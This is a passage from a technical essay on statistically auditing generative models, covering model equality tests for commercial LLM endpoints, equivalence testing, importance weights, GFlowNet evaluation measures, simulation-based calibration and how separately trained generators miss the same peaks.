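Testing only for a difference in entropy, rather than for any difference between the distributions, can also take far fewer samples when the difference to be detected is small (Canonne, Scarlett and colleagues, 2026, *Entropy Equivalence Testing*). However, this test could not distinguish generators 1 and 3, because their entropies are identical.

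The formula gives impractically large sample sizes for large spaces. Eleven proteins allow about 3 × 10²² causal graphs, for which it gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ samples. In an open-ended space, such as all theories expressible in English, n has no limit, so for any fixed number of samples there are very different generators that no test can reliably distinguish. A practical test therefore has to assume something about which theories are alike, through the kernel in MMD or the classifier's design in the classifier test.

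### Model Equality Testing

Auditors of commercial language models face a similar problem. Many companies sell access to models whose weights are public, and they can save money by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation) without telling customers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tested whether such services still produced text from the same distribution as the published weights.

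Their test compares completions only with other completions of the same prompt, then averages MMD² over the prompts. The kernel counts the positions where two completions have the same token. The main simulations used 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, with completions of up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten completions per prompt from each model and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test's median power (the probability of detecting a difference that exists) was 77.4 per cent for quantisation or watermarking.

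Gao and colleagues prove that the kernel compares only how often each token appears at each position. It therefore misses differences that appear only in combinations of tokens, just as counting shared arrows misses differences that appear only in combinations of arrows. This may explain its one clear failure in the simulations, where it gained power only slowly against models stored at 16-bit precision. Some of the other tests, which were based on exact repeats or shared substrings, eventually detected that change every time. For most other alterations, the kernel needed far fewer samples than those tests did.

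Gao and colleagues then audited 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024, each serving one of four Meta Llama models from one of nine companies. They found that 11 endpoints differed from the published weights. Running a model at 16-bit precision to save resources is common and mostly harmless, so an endpoint failed only if it differed from both the full-precision and the 16-bit versions. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Some differences were large, and Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model.

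For theory generators, datasets would replace prompts, and a first check could use just ten theories for each of 25 datasets. The kernel would suit causal graphs, where each possible arrow has a fixed position. It would work less well for theories in prose, because one extra word near the beginning shifts the position of every word after it.

### More sensitive successors

The MMD test can miss a company that serves the advertised model most of the time and a cheaper one for the rest. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that detection fell to chance level when another model answered 20 per cent of requests. The w² formula explains much of this, since mixing in 20 per cent of another model gives only 4 per cent of the MMD² that full substitution would. The paper also reports that copies of the same model could be quite far apart, even at a reputable company.

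*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one response per prompt from the API provider. It ranks that response among many from a trusted copy of the model. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates the fraction of requests that another model handles. *KBF* (2026) looks for questions at the edge of a model's knowledge, where a cheaper model is likely to answer differently. Across 16 commercial endpoints, it detected all 155 substitutions that would have saved the provider money and raised no false alarms in 16 controls.

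Other methods try to detect any change at all. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that some companies report for a single token, and its method can detect one step of additional training. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) achieves similar sensitivity from the output alone. Its method searches for prompts on which two tokens are almost equally likely to come first in the output, because a tiny change to the model then makes one of them appear every time. With hourly checks costing about $2 a year, this method gave a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one 90 per cent of the time, against 61 per cent for a version of Gao and colleagues' test at the same cost. Over 23 days, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints.

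Datasets on which two theories are almost tied might be similarly sensitive probes for theory generators. But the change from a single training step rarely matters to a user, and a test that can detect it will flag almost every pair of separately trained networks as different.

### Testing against a tolerance

Exact equality is the wrong hypothesis to test for trained generators, because training stops short of the optimum and two finite networks will practically never match exactly. An auditor who draws enough samples will always reject equality. Failing to reject it is no more informative, because a test with few samples may miss even a large difference. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) makes both points about statistical models in general.

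The remedy is to choose a tolerance, the largest difference that does not matter, before looking at the samples. To show that two generators differ by more than this, the auditor assumes that they are within the tolerance and looks for evidence against that assumption. A test for equivalence reverses this and assumes that they differ by more than the tolerance, so a small sample leaves the question open instead of giving false reassurance.

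For a single marginal, a confidence interval can do both. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05, the marginals are near 0.5 and each generator supplies 1,000 theories. The standard error of the difference is again 0.022, so a 90 per cent interval extends 0.037 on either side of the measured difference.

| Measured gap | 90 per cent interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.027 to 0.047 | Equivalent within the tolerance |
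| 0.03 | −0.007 to 0.067 | Undecided |
| 0.10 | 0.063 to 0.137 | Different by more than the tolerance |

Checking that the interval lies within the tolerance amounts to running two one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, one for each end of the tolerance range. With 250 theories from each generator, the interval would extend 0.074 on either side of the estimate. This is too wide to fit within the tolerance, so no result could establish equivalence.

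Equivalence is harder to test for whole distributions because the permutation test no longer applies. Shuffling samples between generators simulates identical generators, but an equivalence test requires the results expected when the generators differ by exactly the margin allowed. Liu and Gandy instead test whether MMD is below a chosen margin. A version based on the normal distribution declared equivalence too often when the margin or the sample was small. A version based on resampling the data controlled this error but was less likely to detect true equivalence.

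Tolerance also raises the number of samples needed. In *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing*, Canonne, Jain and colleagues (2021) studied how many samples are needed to distinguish distributions at most e₁ apart from distributions at least e₂ apart. For 29,281 graphs, with e₁ = 0.05 and e₂ = 0.1, their lower bound is of order 70,000 samples, compared with 20,000 for testing exact equality. Their test could need up to about ten times the lower bound. With a much smaller tolerance, e₁ around 0.007, the number of samples would stay of the same order as for exact equality.

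A laboratory has to choose the tolerance itself, because the statistics do not determine it. It could use the smallest gap that would change its choice of experiment, or the range of variation among ordinary training runs. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) took a similar approach when testing whether additional training had made a language model's output more toxic. In one experiment, they set the tolerance to the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. The test detected all five retrained versions.

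Their test also lets an auditor stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Checking an ordinary p-value after every batch makes a false alarm more likely. Richter and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1 and rises or falls with bets on how the two models will differ in each new batch. If the difference is within the tolerance, the score has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, no matter how often the auditor looks. They usually needed hundreds of prompts to detect a change. They warn that the test is not designed for rare, isolated changes, such as a hidden behaviour that only one unusual prompt triggers.

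### Many hypotheses and many datasets

The threshold that limits false alarms among 110 possible arrows has to be higher when an audit covers several datasets. Five datasets give 550 marginals to test. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of tests, here 0.05/550, which raises the threshold from 3.5 standard errors to about 3.9. Gao and colleagues used it to combine results from three sets of prompts, testing each at a third of the overall rate. With permutation tests, the correction also requires more shuffles, because a thousand shuffles cannot give a p-value below about 0.001, and significance across 550 tests requires one below 0.0001.

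Bonferroni is stricter than necessary when hypotheses overlap, as they do when two arrows nearly always appear together. A permutation test can account for this overlap. After each shuffle, the auditor computes the gap for every arrow in standard errors and records only the largest. An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 95 per cent of these maxima. With several datasets, the auditor must shuffle only within each dataset, because different data warrant different theories.

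A difference may be too small to detect in any one dataset but have the same direction in all of them. Averaging the statistic over datasets before testing, as Gao and colleagues do over prompts, can reveal it and requires only one test. An auditor who tries ten kernels or classifiers and reports the most striking result has run ten tests, and should either correct for all ten or use half of the samples to choose the kernel or classifier and the other half to run the test.

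An auditor needs to correct for multiple tests to claim that two generators differ on at least one of 550 hypotheses, but not to claim that they are equivalent on all 550. The equivalence claim requires every test to succeed, and generators that differ by more than the tolerance on even one hypothesis have at most a 5 per cent chance of passing that test. However, two generators that are equivalent on every hypothesis may still fail one of the 550 tests by chance, so each marginal needs enough samples to make such a failure very unlikely.

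## Checking generators against the probabilities they should match

Two generators that share an error, like the pair that flattened the four-theory posterior to 0.25 for every theory, can pass every two-sample test. An auditor can catch this error if two numbers are available for every sampled theory t: the probability q(t) with which the generator produces it, and the unnormalised target. Their ratio is the *weight* of the theory:

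w(t) = prior × likelihood / q(t)

If q is the posterior, every theory's weight equals the denominator in Bayes' rule, usually written Z (no relation to the theory Z). The auditor can check this without knowing the denominator, by seeing whether different theories have the same weight.

The table gives the weights for the four theories, assuming that Z is 0.01.

| Posterior probability | Prior × likelihood | Weight under generator 1 | Weight under generator 3 | Weight under a flattened generator |
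|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.016 |
| 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.012 |
| 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.004 |

Generator 1 has no error, so its weights are constant. The flattened generator's weights vary by a factor of four, so we can detect its error without a second generator. A generator produces a theory too rarely if the theory's weight is above Z, and too often if it is below Z.

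Statisticians use the same weights in importance sampling, which corrects samples that come from the wrong distribution. They estimate a hypothesis's marginal probability by dividing the total weight of the sampled theories in which it is true by the total weight of all sampled theories. The plain average of the weights estimates Z, because the sum of w(t)q(t) over all theories equals the sum of prior times likelihood. The more the weights vary, the less precise these estimates are. The effective sample size is roughly (Σw)²/Σw², which is about 470 for 1,000 theories from generator 3 and 830 for 1,000 from the flattened generator.

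### Ranking generators without knowing Z

The weights also measure how far a generator is from the posterior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior p is the average of log(q(t)/p(t)) over theories that the generator samples. Since p(t) = w(t)q(t)/Z, the ratio q(t)/p(t) is Z/w(t), and so

divergence of q from the posterior = log Z − average of log w(t) over the generator's samples

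The divergence is never negative, so the average of log w cannot exceed log Z. Two generators with the same prior, data and likelihood have the same Z, which cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. The generator with the higher average therefore has the smaller divergence from the posterior, and the difference between the averages equals the difference between the divergences. In the example, the average is −4.61 for generator 1, −4.73 for the flattened generator, −5.02 for generator 3 and −5.52 for generator 4, which produces only the best theory. An auditor who did not know Z could rank the four generators but could not tell that generator 1 matched the posterior exactly.

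The ranking needs few samples. For generator 3, log w has a standard deviation of 0.89, so its average over 1,000 theories has a standard error of 0.03.

However, a different measure of distance can reverse the order, because the average of log w penalises implausible theories much more heavily than missing ones. Suppose one generator omits a peak that holds 20 per cent of the posterior and is otherwise correct. Its divergence is −log 0.8, or 0.22 nats, and its total variation distance from the posterior is 0.2. Another generator matches the posterior in 90 per cent of its samples but draws the other 10 per cent from theories whose combined posterior probability is one in a million. Its total variation distance is 0.1, but its divergence is 1.06 nats.

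In *Evaluating GFlowNet from Partial Episodes for Stable and Flexible Policy-Based Training*, Niu, Wu and Qian (2026) use the same identity during training. Because Z is constant, raising the average of log w reduces the divergence by the same amount. They therefore train an additional network to estimate this average and adjust the generator to raise it. Their tests include learning the structure of causal graphs.

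### The training loss as a spread of weights

One of the standard GFlowNet losses, trajectory balance, is already a measure of how much the weights vary. It applies to a whole construction history, the sequence of steps that builds a theory. The weight of a history is the unnormalised target of the finished theory, times the backward probability of the history, divided by its forward probability. The loss is

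(log Ẑ − log w(history))²

where Ẑ is a number that the network learns along with its probabilities. With the best choice of Ẑ, the average loss is the variance of log w over the histories used for training.

Whitammer, Lahlou and colleagues (2022) showed in *GFlowNets and Variational Inference* that when a network trains on its own samples, the gradient of this loss for the sampling network is, on average, twice the gradient of the divergence of the network's histories from the target histories. Each step therefore reduces that divergence, while log Ẑ follows a running average of log w. When the true Z is known, researchers can compare it with the learned value, as *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* (2025) does.

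A generator can have a large loss even when its distribution is close to the target. *Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) considers a tree whose leaves should all have the same probability and a network that gives one leaf almost none. With a million leaves, the total variation distance from the target is about one in a million, yet the loss at that leaf has no upper limit. An auditor who finds one enormous weight should therefore check how much posterior probability the theory could hold before concluding that the generator is poor.

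### Four peaks and cross-scoring

A small loss can be misleading too. Suppose the posterior has four equal peaks, A, B, C and D, each a single theory with an unnormalised target of 0.0025, so Z is again 0.01. Generator 11 produces A half the time and B the other half, and generator 12 does the same with C and D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Generator 11 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
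| Generator 12 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every theory that generator 11 samples has a weight of 0.0025/0.5 = 0.005. The weights are constant, so by this check the generator looks perfect. Their average estimates Z, but it is half the true value because it includes only the theories that the generator can produce. Generator 12 has the same constant weight and gives the same wrong estimate. The two generators tie in the ranking, each with a divergence of log 2, and neither set of weights shows that half the posterior is missing.

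The auditor can detect the omission by scoring each generator's samples with the other generator's probabilities. If generator 12 gives theory A a probability of one in a million (a trained network rarely gives exactly zero), the weight of A under generator 12 is 0.0025/0.000001, or 2,500, which is half a million times the weight of the theories that generator 12 samples itself. Mixing the two generators in equal parts also reveals the omission, because each peak then has a probability of almost exactly 0.25 and a weight of 0.01, which doubles the estimate of Z.

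Cross-scoring also shows which generator is at fault when one produces a theory often and the other almost never does. If the theory's unnormalised target value is comparable to those of other common theories, the theory is plausible and the second generator has missed it. If the value is far lower, the first generator is producing implausible theories. In the four-peak example, the target shows that both generators have missed plausible theories.

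If generator 13 covers A and B, like generator 11, all the weights are 0.005, regardless of which generator produces or scores the sample. The estimates of Z and all the marginals agree. Cross-scoring cannot detect that C and D are missing because neither generator ever samples a theory from them.

Taking more samples rarely helps. If a generator assigns a probability of one in a million to a peak containing a quarter of the posterior, its weights still average to Z in principle, but only because the rare samples from that peak have enormous weights. The chance that 1,000 samples include one of these is about 0.1 per cent. Without one, the auditor sees nearly constant weights, a large effective sample size and an estimate of Z that is a quarter too low.

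### Guarantees that need draws from the posterior

Recent proofs show how accurate a GFlowNet must be when its loss is small, under a condition that rules out the blind spot. Lei and colleagues show that if log w is within c of log Ẑ for every possible history, the total variation distance from the posterior is at most 1 − e^(−2c), or about 0.095 for c = 0.05. Because nobody can check every history, they also give a version based on samples from both the generator and the posterior. If 1,000 histories from each all meet the condition with c = 0.05, the distance is at most 0.113 with 95 per cent confidence.

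The second set of histories is hard to obtain because it must come from the posterior, and an auditor who could sample from the posterior would not need the generator. Lei and colleagues draw these histories exactly on small test problems. For RNA sequences, where that is infeasible, they use the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences found so far, and the guarantee then covers only those sequences. For generator 11, such a guarantee would cover A and B. On the RNA problem, using the probabilities was still more informative than using samples alone. A distance estimated from 100,000 sampled sequences stopped improving during training, while bounds computed from 1,000 histories kept showing progress.

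Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, bound the sum of the divergences in both directions. The divergence of the posterior from q is the average of log w over the posterior minus log Z. Adding the earlier formula cancels log Z:

sum of the two divergences = average of log w over the posterior − average of log w over q

Their bound on this sum grows with the square root of the average training loss, so a loss 100 times smaller gives a bound ten times smaller. The bound also contains a coverage factor, which is large if training rarely visits the histories on which the generator and the target disagree. If training never visits some of those histories, the factor is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Generator 11 could have a training loss of zero because its training never visited the histories on which it disagrees with the target.

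### Recent ways of assessing GFlowNets

Much of the field has relied on weaker measures. One common score divides the average reward of the samples by the average expected under the posterior, and caps the result at 1. Generator 4 gets a perfect score because it always produces the best theory, while generator 3 gets 0.7. *Revisiting Non-Acyclic GFlowNets in Discrete Environments* makes the same objection to using the average reward itself. In *When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?*, da Silva, Alves and colleagues (2025) found the problem in practice. They trained two GFlowNet variants with a constraint removed, which provably gave them the wrong target. Both scored 100 per cent on every task where they were tested, while an ordinary GFlowNet that had learned the distribution far better scored between 81 and 97 per cent.

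Their alternative, flow consistency in subgraphs, compares q with the target on small random sets of theories. Within each set, the auditor rescales the generator's probabilities to add up to one, does the same with the unnormalised targets, which removes Z, and computes the total variation distance between the two. For a set containing the best and worst of the four theories, the rescaled probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 under the target and 0.2 and 0.8 under generator 3, so the distance is 0.6. The measure is the average distance over many sets. If every possible set has some chance of being selected, it is zero only for a perfect generator. On two test problems, its rank correlations with the true total variation distance were 0.99 and 0.90, and it took up to a thousand times less computation.

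In their implementation, each set is a batch of objects produced by a fixed sampling procedure, and the choice of procedure affects the score. For generator 11, the set of A and B gives a distance of zero while the set of A and C gives 0.5, so a procedure that never reaches C or D would give this generator a perfect score.

A simpler check is to plot log q(t) against the logarithm of the unnormalised target. For a perfect generator the points lie on a line with slope 1, because the two logarithms differ only by the constant log Z. Deleu did this for 1,000 sampled graphs with 20 variables, where there were too many possible graphs to list, and found a slope close to 1. He warns that the graphs came from the generator itself, so the plot covers only the peaks it had found. *GFlowState* (2026), a tool for inspecting GFlowNets during training, uses a separate reference set of objects for this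 reason, and mentions the correlation between the two logarithms as a typical summary. The slope is a safer summary, because a generator that samples in proportion to the square root of the target produces weak theories too often, yet has a perfect correlation and a slope of 0.5.

When a problem is small enough to list every object, researchers can compare the generator's whole distribution with the exact one. *Generative Flow Networks for Model Adaptation in Digital Twins of Natural Systems* (2026) does so by ranking the probabilities and finds close agreement, although in some settings the network produces the best candidates too often. The theories need to be in the same order for both distributions, because sorting each list by its own probabilities would make generator 3 appear to match the posterior exactly.

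Checks against the target can also find errors that every network of a given design shares. Many GFlowNets use graph neural networks, which cannot distinguish certain steps that lead to different graphs and so must give those steps equal probability. In one of da Silva and colleagues' examples, two graphs should have had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, but the standard network gave each 0.5 throughout training. Two such networks would agree perfectly, but the weights of the two graphs would differ by a factor of nine.

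### Adding up the construction orders

All of this assumes that the auditor can compute q(t), which is often difficult. A GFlowNet gives the probability of each step, and multiplying these gives the probability of building a graph in one particular order. But q(t) is the sum of these probabilities over all possible orders. The graphs that Deleu's generator sampled for the 11 proteins had about 11 arrows on average, and 11 arrows can be added in nearly 40 million orders.

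For very small problems, a program can compute the sum exactly. It starts with one unit of probability at the empty graph, tracks how that probability flows from graph to graph, and records how much stops at each one. This gives q for every graph at once, but Deleu reports that it becomes impractical at seven variables.

For larger graphs, Deleu estimates q(t) by removing the arrows of the finished graph one at a time in random order. Each sequence of removals, when reversed, gives an order in which the graph could have been built. The average forward probability of these orders, multiplied by the number of possible orders, is an unbiased estimate of q(t). It can be very noisy, because a few orders may account for most of the total. Deleu therefore runs a beam search, which builds the graph step by step and keeps only the most probable partial orders. He sums the probabilities of the orders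 it finds and estimates the rest by random sampling. The estimate is still unbiased and varies less, but he expects it to become less reliable as graphs grow.

Taking the logarithm introduces a bias even when the estimate of q(t) has none. Suppose a graph has two arrows and the two orders have probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, so that q(t) is 0.4. An estimate from one random order is either 0.6 or 0.2, which averages to 0.4. But the average of the logarithms is −1.06, while log 0.4 is −0.92. On average, the noise makes log q too low by 0.14 and log w too high by 0.14, which makes the generator look better than it is. A comparison of two generators therefore unfairly favors the one with noisier estimates.

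Using the weights of whole histories avoids this bias and needs no sum over orders. The average of log w over histories is never higher than the average over finished theories, so any error lowers the generator's score. However, the score also penalises a generator for building theories along the wrong routes, even if it produces those theories with the right frequencies. To keep the comparison fair, the auditor should score each generator with the backward probabilities it was trained on.

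A generator that writes theories as text from left to right can produce each text in only one order, so the probability of a text is a simple product of conditional probabilities. The probability of a theory is harder to compute because it is a sum over all the paraphrases that count as that theory.

### When the likelihood is an estimate

In a Scientist AI, the likelihood would be a neural network's estimate, so the weights would compare the generator with an estimated target. If the estimate is wrong, a generator that matches it exactly has constant weights but the wrong distribution. Random noise in the estimates makes the weights vary even if the generator is perfect.

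If two laboratories each train their own likelihood estimator, Z does not cancel and the argument for ranking their generators no longer holds. Suppose the second laboratory's estimator gives every theory twice the likelihood that the first's does. The posterior is unchanged, but Z doubles, so the second laboratory's average log w rises by 0.69 without any improvement in its generator.

The auditor can separate the two sources of difference by calculating each generator's weights with each laboratory's likelihoods. If each generator has constant weights under its own laboratory's likelihoods but not under the other's, and cross-scoring shows no missed peaks, the difference between the generators comes from the estimators. To rank the generators, the auditor needs one common likelihood, perhaps from a slow but accurate simulation. The simulation has to run only for the sampled theories, so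 each run can use far more computation than was practical during training.

### Simulation-based calibration

Unlike the other checks, *simulation-based calibration* provides a theory from the posterior that did not come from a generator. The auditor draws a theory from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, and gives only the dataset to the generator. The hidden theory is a draw from the posterior for that dataset, because drawing a theory and then simulating data produces pairs with the same distribution as drawing a dataset and then a theory from its posterior.

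If the generator is correct, the hidden theory should be indistinguishable from the generator's samples. The auditor picks a numerical property, such as the predicted effect of a drug, and ranks the hidden theory among, say, nine sampled ones, breaking ties at random. All ten ranks should be equally likely, so over 1,000 simulated datasets each should occur about 100 times, give or take 10. If the hidden theory ranks near either end too often, the generator's theories vary too little, as they would if it tended to miss peaks. If it ranks near the middle too often, they vary too much. Marginals can be checked in a similar way. Among hypotheses to which the generator gives a probability of 0.7, about 70 per cent should be true of the hidden theory.

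When q is computable, the auditor can also use the hidden theories to rank generators, by averaging log q(hidden theory) over the simulated datasets. The gap between two generators' averages equals the gap between their average divergences, now measured from the posterior to the generator. Divergence in this direction penalises missed peaks heavily. The auditor needs to be able to simulate data but doesn't need to calculate likelihoods. Two generators that regularly miss the same peaks would both score badly, even though they would agree with each other.

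The simulated theories have to be drawn from the generator's prior. Deleu's five-variable datasets would not qualify, because he drew the underlying graphs with five arrows on average but gave the generator a uniform prior over graphs. This mismatch didn't matter in his experiment, because he compared the generator with the exact posterior for each dataset. In a calibration test, however, it could make even a generator that samples from the exact posterior fail.

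A generator can pass the test without sampling from the correct posterior. One that ignores the data and samples from the prior passes whenever theories are ranked by a property that doesn't depend on the data, since the hidden theory also came from the prior. This generator and a correct one would both look calibrated while producing very different theories. Ranking theories by how well they fit the simulated data reveals the problem, because the hidden theory would fit unusually well compared with samples from the prior.

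Compute is the main obstacle to checking calibration on simulated datasets for GFlowNets like Deleu's. They learn the posterior for a single dataset, so each simulated dataset requires a new training run, whereas a network that takes the dataset as an input needs only one. Even then, the check measures average calibration over simulated datasets, so a generator that does well may still miss a peak in the posterior for the real data.

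## How separately trained generators differ and how they fail together

Many differences between separately trained generators have ordinary explanations. Sometimes two laboratories train towards different distributions without noticing. Suppose theory W takes two more bits to express in the second laboratory's theory language than in the first's. Its prior then falls by a factor of four relative to the other theories, and the posterior over W, X, Y and Z changes from (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) to about (0.14, 0.43, 0.29, 0.14). The total variation distance between these posteriors is 0.26, nearly as large as the 0.3 between generators 1 and 3, although both laboratories' generators may be flawless.

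Different data have a similar effect. If one laboratory leaves out a measurement that has probability 0.8 under W and 0.4 under X, the odds of W against X fall from 4:3 to 2:3. Another possible cause is temperature, a setting that raises the target to a power before training. Squaring the target turns the original posterior into about (0.53, 0.30, 0.13, 0.03), which keeps the theories in the same order but increases the ratios between their probabilities. A power below one flattens the posterior.

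More data usually reduce the effect of different priors, but not their effect on the relative probabilities of Markov equivalent diagrams. If one of two equivalent diagrams is four times as probable as the other under the prior, it is also four times as probable under the posterior, however many observations there are.

### Finding one peak before the other

Generators with the same target can also differ because training finds some peaks earlier than others. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* illustrates this with a chain of 100 states. At each state the generator either stops or moves to the next. Stopping at either end has a reward of 101, and stopping anywhere else has a reward of 1. The rewards add up to 300, so a correct generator stops at the start with probability 101/300, or about 34 per cent.

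A generator that has learned the right proportions for only the first eleven states stops at the start 91 per cent of the time, because 101 of the 111 units of reward found so far are there, so it rarely reaches the far end. In the paper's test, a generator that trained only on its own samples needed about 190,000 of them to find the far end and had not converged after 200,000. Common remedies, such as taking some steps at random, were not enough.

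Two runs with different random numbers are unlikely to find the far end at the same point in training. If training stops after only one has found it, that generator will have two peaks and the other only one, even though the recipes are identical. The same can happen with causal graphs when construction has to pass through implausible small graphs to reach a plausible large one.

### A low loss with a peak missing

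Developers might expect the training loss to reveal a missed peak. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, show why it often does not. They divide the possible constructions into those that lead to easily reached peaks and those that lead to hard ones, and split the average loss accordingly:

average loss = Q(easy) × average loss on easy + Q(hard) × average loss on hard

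Q is the share of training examples in each group. A generator that trains on its own samples determines Q itself, so a peak that it rarely samples adds almost nothing to the average loss. Suppose a peak holds a quarter of the posterior, but the generator samples it with probability one in a million. The trajectory balance loss on that peak is about 160, but it adds only 0.00016 to the average. The training signal from the peak shrinks by the same factor, so training does little to correct the generator.

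A GFlowNet's objective has one correct solution only if the balance condition holds for every way of building every theory. A generator that trains only on its own samples, like generator 11, can reach zero loss on any subset of the theories if it gets their relative proportions right. Four equal peaks have 15 non-empty subsets, so 15 distributions have zero loss, and only one of them is the posterior. A real network can never reach the other 14 exactly, but training can stay close to one of them for a long time.

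Larger batches help little, as Younis, Viviano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mixture of GFlowNets*. A generator that reaches a peak with probability ε needs about 1/ε samples to find it once. If reaching the peak takes ten steps and the generator picks each one with probability 0.1, it needs about ten billion samples, and doubling the batch size only halves the number of batches needed.

*Boosted GFlowNets* proposes training a second generator on the part of the reward that the first has not captured, then pooling the two. In the tests, a walker starts in the middle of a 31 by 31 grid and takes 30 steps, and its final position represents a theory. One reward landscape has a ring of high reward near the start and another farther out. On this landscape, a single GFlowNet trained for 10,000 rounds had an error of 0.0017, averaged over six runs. Training the first generator for 3,000 rounds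 and the second for the remaining 7,000 reduced the error to 0.00026. These figures appear to be averages over the 961 positions, which would make the total variation distances from the target roughly 0.8 and 0.12. The single GFlowNet's error varied by less than one per cent between runs, so all six runs failed almost equally.

### How much training runs vary

Results can vary little between runs whether the generator succeeds or fails. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* includes a task in which the generator writes strings of 16 brackets and should learn to produce all 1,430 strings in which every bracket has a partner. The table shows how many different correct strings appeared among 16,000 samples, with the standard deviation across runs, and the error in the total probability of correct strings. In two of the three methods, a second GFlowNet supplies extra training examples.

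| Training examples | Correct strings found, out of 1,430 | Error in their total probability |
|---|---|---|
| The generator's own samples | 23 ± 3 | 0.92 ± 0.00 |
| Own samples plus novel ones | 473 ± 640 | 0.63 ± 0.41 |
| Own samples plus ones with a high loss | 1,425 ± 2 | 0.01 ± 0.01 |

Only the middle method varied much between runs. Runs of the first method were as consistent as runs of the third on these two figures. String length does not predict the failure either, because training a generator on its own samples worked very well for strings of 24 brackets.

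The variation was even larger when Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues generated short proteins that might kill microbes. At one setting, a single GFlowNet found an average of about 70,000 different high-scoring proteins over five runs, with a standard deviation of about 105,000. Since no run can find fewer than zero, a minority of the runs must have found most of the proteins. The researchers write that boosting found more proteins in every condition, but their results do not support this for both variants of the method. At the highest noise setting, the single GFlowNet found about 5,000 proteins, the variant that subtracts the first generator's share from the target found about 60,000, and the other variant found only 163.

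The evidence for causal graphs is less clear. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents* compared its three training methods on graphs with 5 to 13 variables. On 13 variables, their scores for identifying true arrows were 0.55 to 0.57, where guessing gives 0.5, and the differences between methods were smaller than the variation between runs. These scores do not measure how many peaks each generator missed, so most of the evidence on missed peaks comes from grids and strings that researchers designed to have peaks.

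Researchers in simulation-based science often use *amortised* inference, in which they train one network on many simulated datasets so that it can give an approximate posterior for a new dataset without further training. Such networks can disagree when simulations are scarce, the problem that Delaunoy and colleagues addressed. In Young's linear model, this disagreement can badly misstate scientific uncertainty. The variance between networks is only a quarter of the correct posterior variance if the random starting weights are half as large as the weights that the prior allows, and four times the correct variance if they are twice as large.

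*How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) defines two measures of how much amortised networks differ when they have the same size and training settings but different random seeds and simulated data. One is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, averaged over test points, and the other is how often their most probable answers differ. The two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. If one network gives an outcome a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.6, they choose the same answer, but the divergence is 0.063 nats, or 11 per cent of the total entropy. If the probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the answers differ, but the divergence is only 0.0002 nats.

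The paper also estimates how far a network is from the best possible one. That network is unavailable, so the paper uses a network trained on far more simulated datasets as the reference. Errors in the reference network bias the estimate.

### Three generators on the same ring

Training several generators does not reveal a missed peak if all of them miss it. Dall'Antonia, Belieni and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Cooperative GFlowNets*, tested this on the 31 by 31 grid with two rings, an inner one of radius 3 and an outer one of radius 12. The outer ring is longer, so it holds about 80 per cent of the target's probability. The researchers trained three ordinary GFlowNets independently, with 2,000 updates each, and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. They calculated each generator's distribution exactly, so sampling noise does not affect the results.

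All nine generators settled on the inner ring. Each assigned a probability below 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ to the region beyond a radius of 7.5, which contains the outer ring. An auditor would need more than four billion samples from one generator to expect one from that region. The table compares the pooled distribution of the three generators with that of three cooperating generators.

| | Probability beyond radius 7.5 | Total variation distance from the target |
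|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.7996 | 0 |
| Independent generators | below 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.7996 in all three experiments |
| Cooperating generators | 0.770 ± 0.015 | 0.082 ± 0.024 |

The missing ring accounts for the independent generators' entire distance from the target. Their shared failure probably comes from the starting point. By a rough calculation, a walker that chooses among its five moves with equal probability ends within one unit of the inner ring in about a third of walks and within one unit of the outer ring in about one in 180. Every run therefore gets far more examples of the inner ring early in training, whatever its random seed. Once a generator has learned to go there, it rarely visits the outer ring.

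Runs can fail just as badly in different ways. On a larger grid with eight equal peaks in a circle around the start, five single GFlowNets each ended at a distance of 0.8750 from the target, which is the distance for a generator that finds only one of the eight peaks. If each run finds a peak at random, two runs will usually find different ones, and comparing even a few samples will show that something is wrong. On the two rings, one peak is easier for every run to reach, so comparing runs does not reveal the other peak.

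Pooling the ring generators in different proportions cannot restore the outer ring. With weights a₁, a₂ and a₃ that add up to one, the pool gives the outer region the probability

a₁P₁ + a₂P₂ + a₃P₃

where P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the probabilities that the three generators give to it. A weighted average is never larger than its largest term, so the result stays below 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Reweighting individual samples by the target fails in practice, because there are no samples from the outer ring to reweight. Cross-scoring fails for the same reason.

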